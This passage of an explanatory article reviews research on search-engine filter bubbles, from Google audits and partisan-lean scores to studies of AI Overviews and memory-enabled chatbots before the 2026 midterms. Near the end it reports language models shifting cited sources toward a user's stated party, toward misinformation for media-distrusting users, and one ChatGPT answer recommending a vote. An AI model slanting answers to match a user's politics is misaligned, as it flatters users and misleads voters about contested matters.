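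Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results. The citations were also more spread out, with the five most common sites supplying 20.0% of them, compared with 47.0% of first-page links. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the cited sites averaged 0.732 and the first-page links 0.611. But the top three links, which people are most likely to use, scored slightly higher than the citations. Grossman and colleagues found that, for questions about politicians, AI Overviews used government sites such as congress.gov less often than the ordinary results did, and news sites such as Politico more often.

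Xu and colleagues then used a language model to split the AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and check each one against the cited pages. They found that 11.0% lacked support. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with each other on 1.4%. Among claims about politics, 6.4% lacked support.

Some of these claims may have had support that the researchers could not see. The researchers did not collect text from social media or video sites, and weather forecasts had often changed by the time they fetched the page. If the missing social media and video pages supported every claim they could have, the overall rate would fall to about 5.3%.

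A claim supported by a cited source can still be false. Grossman and colleagues searched for the winner of a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua hours before it began, and the AI Overview named Paul. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, supported this.

Unlike most answer boxes in 2017, AI Overviews usually link to sources, but few people click on them. Chapekis and colleagues found that people clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. This difference remained after the researchers controlled for query wording and each person's habits, but they caution that their data can't establish whether the overviews caused it. They also collected the result pages in April, after the searches,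 so some people may have seen a different page.

Grossman and colleagues ran a small test similar to the audit's comparison of standard and private windows, which these studies did not repeat. They searched for 100 queries in a signed-in Chrome browser and, at the same time, through an automated service. The sources in the AI Overviews had an average rank-biased overlap of 0.67 between the browser and the service, the same as between two runs of the service. For ordinary results, the overlap was 0.79 between the browser and the service and 0.81 between two runs. Being signed in made little or no difference on the one laptop tested, but results varied considerably by chance, especially the sources in the AI Overviews.

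## What the findings mean for the filter-bubble claim

A search engine puts people in filter bubbles only if its pages differ from person to person, the differences follow people's politics, and they narrow what people see. In their April 2018 paper, Robertson and colleagues tested only whether pages differ, and only for identical queries. Later studies, some by the same group, tested the rest. Most found that Google shows Democrats and Republicans similar sources and that people's own choices separate them more than its results do. The main exceptions involve location and, more recently, chatbots that store information about their users.

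### What the paired pages tested

Robertson and colleagues compared each person's standard page with that person's own private page, not with anyone else's page. To conclude that two people see the same results, you also have to assume that their private pages match. That assumption is reasonable for neighbors who search at the same moment, but less so for people in different cities.

Democrats and Republicans had similar personalization scores, but the scores don't measure political direction, so the differences in search results could still have been related to politics.

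The researchers also did not measure whether personalization narrowed what people saw. An extra link can make a page more or less varied, and a page can be one-sided without personalization.

The low scores count against the most extreme version of the claim, in which two friends get almost entirely different pages because of their past behavior. If a person's standard page is nearly the same as their private page, and Google did not recognize them in the private window, then Google did little to tailor the standard page to their account or cookies.

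### The dispute over "rigged" results

On 28 August 2018, Trump tweeted that Google's results for "Trump News" showed only the "Fake News Media" and that Google had them "RIGGED, for me & others". Northeastern University's news site replied with *Before Trump's angry tweet, he should have searched Google for Northeastern's research*, in which Wilson described the April paper. He concluded that "we're all seeing the same stuff", with "maybe one or two changes on the page at most" between the two windows.

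Both remarks go further than the data. One or two changes may be typical for a pair of pages but were not the maximum, since the number of components differed by four or more in 6.5% of pairs. "The same stuff" is a claim about different people's pages, which the researchers had not compared in that paper. Wilson also said there were no significant differences between Democrats and Republicans. In the April paper, that was true of how much their pages changed between windows, which is different from what the pages contained.

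The audit's low personalization scores do not rebut Trump's tweet, because his complaint was not about filter bubbles. The filter-bubble claim is that people with different politics get different results, while Trump said that Google was shutting conservative media out of everyone's results. If Google had done so, both windows would have shown the same slanted page, and the personalization score would have been 0.

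Wilson separately called the accusation that Google silences conservative voices "a bridge too far". Google said it does not bias its results toward any political ideology. To check either statement, researchers need a measure of the results' political lean, and the same group published one that November.

### The partisan lean of the results

In their companion paper, Robertson and colleagues scored the websites that appeared in the same 187 people's results. To calculate the scores, they used a large panel of Twitter users who were registered voters and, according to their data page, compared the fractions of Republicans and Democrats who had shared links to each domain. The published scores leave out domains with fewer than 50 shares.

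A score of −1 means only Democrats shared the site, 1 means only Republicans did, and 0 means equal proportions of each party did. The New York Times scores −0.260, MSNBC −0.624, Fox News 0.608 and Breitbart 0.742. The score describes a site's audience, so every article in The New York Times gets −0.260 whatever its author argues, and a site that scores 0 isn't necessarily neutral.

The researchers found "little evidence" for the filter-bubble hypothesis. They did find that results near the bottom of the page leaned further left than results near the top. The lean also varied with the query and the type of component, such as answer boxes.

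Robertson and colleagues measured the effect of ranking by comparing two averages for each page of search results. One counted every result equally, and the other gave more weight to results near the top. For example, a page with three results that score 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, in that order, has a plain average of −0.1. With weights of one half, one third and one sixth, the average is about −0.03. The page leans left on both measures, but the ranking has moved it to the right. On average, Google's rankings also moved pages to the right in the audit.

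This finding is some evidence against Trump's accusation, because Google would be unlikely to put the most left-leaning results at the bottom if it wanted to hide conservative outlets. But it is not conclusive, because Google also decides which sites reach the first page, and comparing two averages of the same results can't show which sites were left out. There is also no agreed neutral page to compare the results with.

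Unlike the April study, the paper can show whether people's search results lean towards their own side, because its score distinguishes left from right. But it used the same sample, which included few Trump supporters, so it could easily have missed a modest difference between the results of Trump's supporters and opponents.

### Differences between places

The paired windows could not reveal differences due to location. Matter and Hodler's experiment used 150 synthetic users to separate the effect of a person's location from that of their habits.

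Matter and Hodler explain in their appendix how they made the habits realistic. They analyzed more than 140 million partisan tweets from the 2018 midterm elections and listed the 100 websites most typical of each party's supporters. Each Democratic or Republican user got ten random sites from its party's list, ten partisan hashtags, and ten search phrases typical of the party, which the economists derived from speeches and tweets by members of Congress. To look like ordinary people, the users also visited popular websites and ran searches with no political content. Their traffic went through home internet connections in their assigned cities, and an outside service confirmed that nearly all of them appeared to be in the right place.

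The political lean of the results depended mainly on the city and much less on the user's habits. The economists say national and local media are important for understanding this. One plausible mechanism is that Google favors local outlets, as Wan and colleagues found for searches about members of Congress. Results would then lean right in areas where the local outlets do.

The findings support one part of the filter-bubble claim and undermine another. Pages did differ politically, but the differences followed the politics of the searcher's location. A Democrat in a Republican city would get much the same results as the Republicans next door. Since many people live among others who share their views, results that match the local politics will often match the individual's too. But the findings give little support to Pariser's mechanism, in which a person's own clicks shape the filter.

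It is unclear why location mattered here when Kliman-Silver and colleagues had found so little effect on searches for politicians in 2015. The search terms may explain the difference, because local outlets have more to report about an election in progress than about a particular politician. The studies also measured different things, and a few changed links can alter a page's political lean without changing much of the page.

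A German project before the 2017 federal election also collected search results from real users in many places. More than 4,000 people contributed results through a browser extension that ran the same searches for parties and leading politicians at set times. The researchers, Tobias Krafft, Michael Gamer and Katharina Zweig, concluded that fewer than two results in ten, on average, could have been personalized in searches for politicians' names, and at most four in ten in searches for parties. These are upper limits because they include differences due to location and chance. Links to local party branches may account for many of the differences in the party searches.

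A 2025 audit, by contrast, found personalized search results on the Israel–Palestine conflict. The 2017 root queries were mostly names of politicians, parties, ideologies and countries, and did not include that conflict or any other specific policy dispute. Low personalization for a query like "Putin" therefore does not guarantee the same for every contested subject.

### Differences in what people search for

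Identical queries make for a clean experiment, but people with different politics may not type the same words. Matter and Hodler found signs of this when they compared their partisan phrases with Google's data on search volume. In states that voted more Republican in 2020, people tended to search more for the conservative phrases relative to the liberal ones, with a correlation of 0.49. People could in principle build their own bubbles this way, even if Google gave everyone the same results for the same query.

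Trielli and Diakopoulos (2020), in *Partisan search behavior and Google results in the 2018 U.S. midterm elections*, tested whether the search terms that liberals and conservatives choose lead to different results. Two weeks before the election, they asked people in California, Ohio and Texas which five search terms they would use to learn about a particular Senate candidate. They set aside the moderates, which left 1,045 liberals and conservatives, then made the two groups equal in size and merged spelling variants. On the day before the election, they ran the remaining 1,878 distinct queries from a single browser with no history, so any difference in the results came from the wording.

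Trielli and Diakopoulos measured similarity by dividing the number of items two groups shared by the size of the smaller group's set. For the Democratic candidate in California, conservatives supplied 195 distinct queries and liberals 170, with 29 in common, an overlap of 29/170, or 0.17. The search results overlapped much more. Conservatives' queries produced 1,056 distinct links and liberals' produced 838, with 365 in common, an overlap of 0.44. Averaged over the six candidates, the overlap was 0.171 for queries and 0.448 for results. When the researchers removed every query that both groups had used, the overlap in results fell by only 16%.

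The sources were even more similar. How often each domain appeared for liberals had an average correlation of 0.985 with how often it appeared for conservatives. Trielli and Diakopoulos call this a "mainstreaming effect" and suggest that Google may have few suitable sites to choose from for any one candidate.

The correlation probably makes the groups' results look more alike than they were. Ten domains supplied more than half of all results for the average candidate, and a few very common sites can produce a high correlation even if the rarer ones differ. More than half of the individual links in the smaller set did not appear in the other group's results. The queries were also fairly neutral. People mostly searched for a candidate's name, background or positions, in words such as "beto policy weed", and a survey about a named candidate gives people little reason to use loaded phrases such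 as "death tax". The researchers also did not account for the order of the results.

### Differences in what people click

In a study that *Nature* published in 2023, Robertson and colleagues, including Lazer and Wilson, studied people's everyday Google searches instead of choosing the queries as before. They asked participants to install an extension that saved the results they saw. According to the preprint, the extension saved 105,327 result pages from 276 people in late 2018 and 227,659 from 459 people between April and December 2020.

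The researchers distinguished three kinds of contact with news. Exposure meant the links that appeared on a person's result pages. Follows were the links that the person visited straight from Google. Engagement covered everything the person visited on the web, however they got there. For each, the researchers calculated the average partisan lean of the news sites, using the scale from the companion paper, and then the gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats:

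| Type of contact | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure on Google | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Follows from Google | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Overall engagement | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The 2020 gap in engagement was as large as the gap between Fox News and Breitbart. The gap in exposure was closer to that between The Washington Post and The New York Times.

Because people chose their own queries, the exposure gap combines the effects of wording, location and personalization. Unless these effects cancelled each other out, none of them can have been large on average. In 2020, strong Republicans saw slightly more right-leaning news than independents, but this difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the words in people's queries.

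Strong Republicans did, however, click on sources that leaned further right than those independents clicked on, by 0.09 in 2018 and 0.06 in 2020, even with queries taken into account. Strong Democrats showed no comparable difference from independents. The researchers concluded that there was no sign of filter bubbles on Google Search but at least some sign of echo chambers, in which people choose to surround themselves with agreeable views.

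Unreliable news followed a similar pattern. In 2020, 0.72% of result pages contained at least one link to an unreliable news site, while such sites made up 1.86% of the average person's engagement with news. The first number is a share of pages, each with many links, so the share of links that led to unreliable sites was lower still. Strong Republicans generally engaged with more unreliable news than strong Democrats, but their search results did not contain more of it.

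This is better evidence about ordinary searching than anything in the 2018 audit, though it comes from a few hundred volunteers who let researchers record their browsing. It also covers only news sites, and it compares group averages, which can hide an unusual minority. Search results can also be equally bad for everyone. Tech Policy Press' *Strong Republicans Asymmetrically Select into Echo Chambers When Searching Google, Researchers Conclude* includes the researchers' warning that their findings do not necessarily make Google's algorithms "normatively unproblematic".

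The Nature study suggests that Google broadens rather than narrows what people see, since their search results were less partisan than the news they chose for themselves. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) placed participants on a political scale from 0 to 10 and measured how much the visitors to each news site varied. The average variance was 2.92 for visits made without Google and 3.59 for visits made through it, so Google brought news sites a more politically mixed audience. That doesn't prove that each person read more varied news, because a site's audience can become more mixed even if every visitor reads only that site.

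### Chatbots that remember their users

Search engines have to infer a person's politics from clicks and locations, but a chatbot with memory of past conversations may have much more direct information.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) tested how details about a user affect the sources that language models cite. In 3,000 trials, six models answered questions about the 2026 midterm elections using fixed search results, while Hagar varied a short note about the user. A note that the user was a Republican moved the cited sources to the right. A note that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media made the models cite sources with misinformation or conspiracy theories 6.3 points more often. These notes were explicit, and the models ran in software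 that Hagar controlled, so the effects may differ in a commercial chatbot.

Researchers at Princeton University tested ChatGPT in the last days before those elections. They recruited 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). A browser extension sent political questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, voting advice and local election news. Two language models from different companies rated each answer from −3 (favors the Democrats) to +3 (favors the Republicans) without being told which answers had used memory.

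This is the 2018 design with memory in place of cookies, plus the noise control that the earlier audit lacked. ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so the researchers calculated:

memory effect = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers in the same setting

Suppose the two answers with memory score 0 and 1, and the two without it both score 0. The four possible pairs of one answer with memory and one without differ by 0.5 on average. The two pairs within the same setting differ by 1 and 0, which also averages 0.5. Subtracting one average from the other gives a memory effect of zero. With only one answer per setting, as in 2018, a researcher who happened to get the 1 would have recorded one point of personalization.

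The effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. (A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings are spread.) The project's summary describes the baseline a little differently, as the gap between two answers without memory. The choice of baseline matters if memory makes answers more erratic. In the example above, it would change the effect from zero to 0.5.

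The researchers also tested whether the differences follow politics, which the 2018 personalization score did not test directly. With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, a very small amount. The judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone.

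A shift towards someone's party can make an answer more balanced. The judges rated one Ohio Republican's answer −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on. For a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy, the rating went from 0 to −3, and the answer recommended voting for the Democrat. An average shift of less than a tenth of a point can include changes as large as these.

Some weaknesses of the 2018 design remain. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can often see a user's full name, approximate location and usage data, much as Google may have recognized people in a private window. The researchers again wrote the questions, so the results don't show what happens when people ask in their own words. An answer that mentions a user's job or family could also reveal to the judges that ChatGPT used memory. The evidence for a shift towards the user's party is weaker (p < 0.05) than the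 evidence that memory changes the slant at all (p < 0.001). The researchers call the analysis preliminary, warn that the numbers may change, and plan a fuller report with additional experiments.
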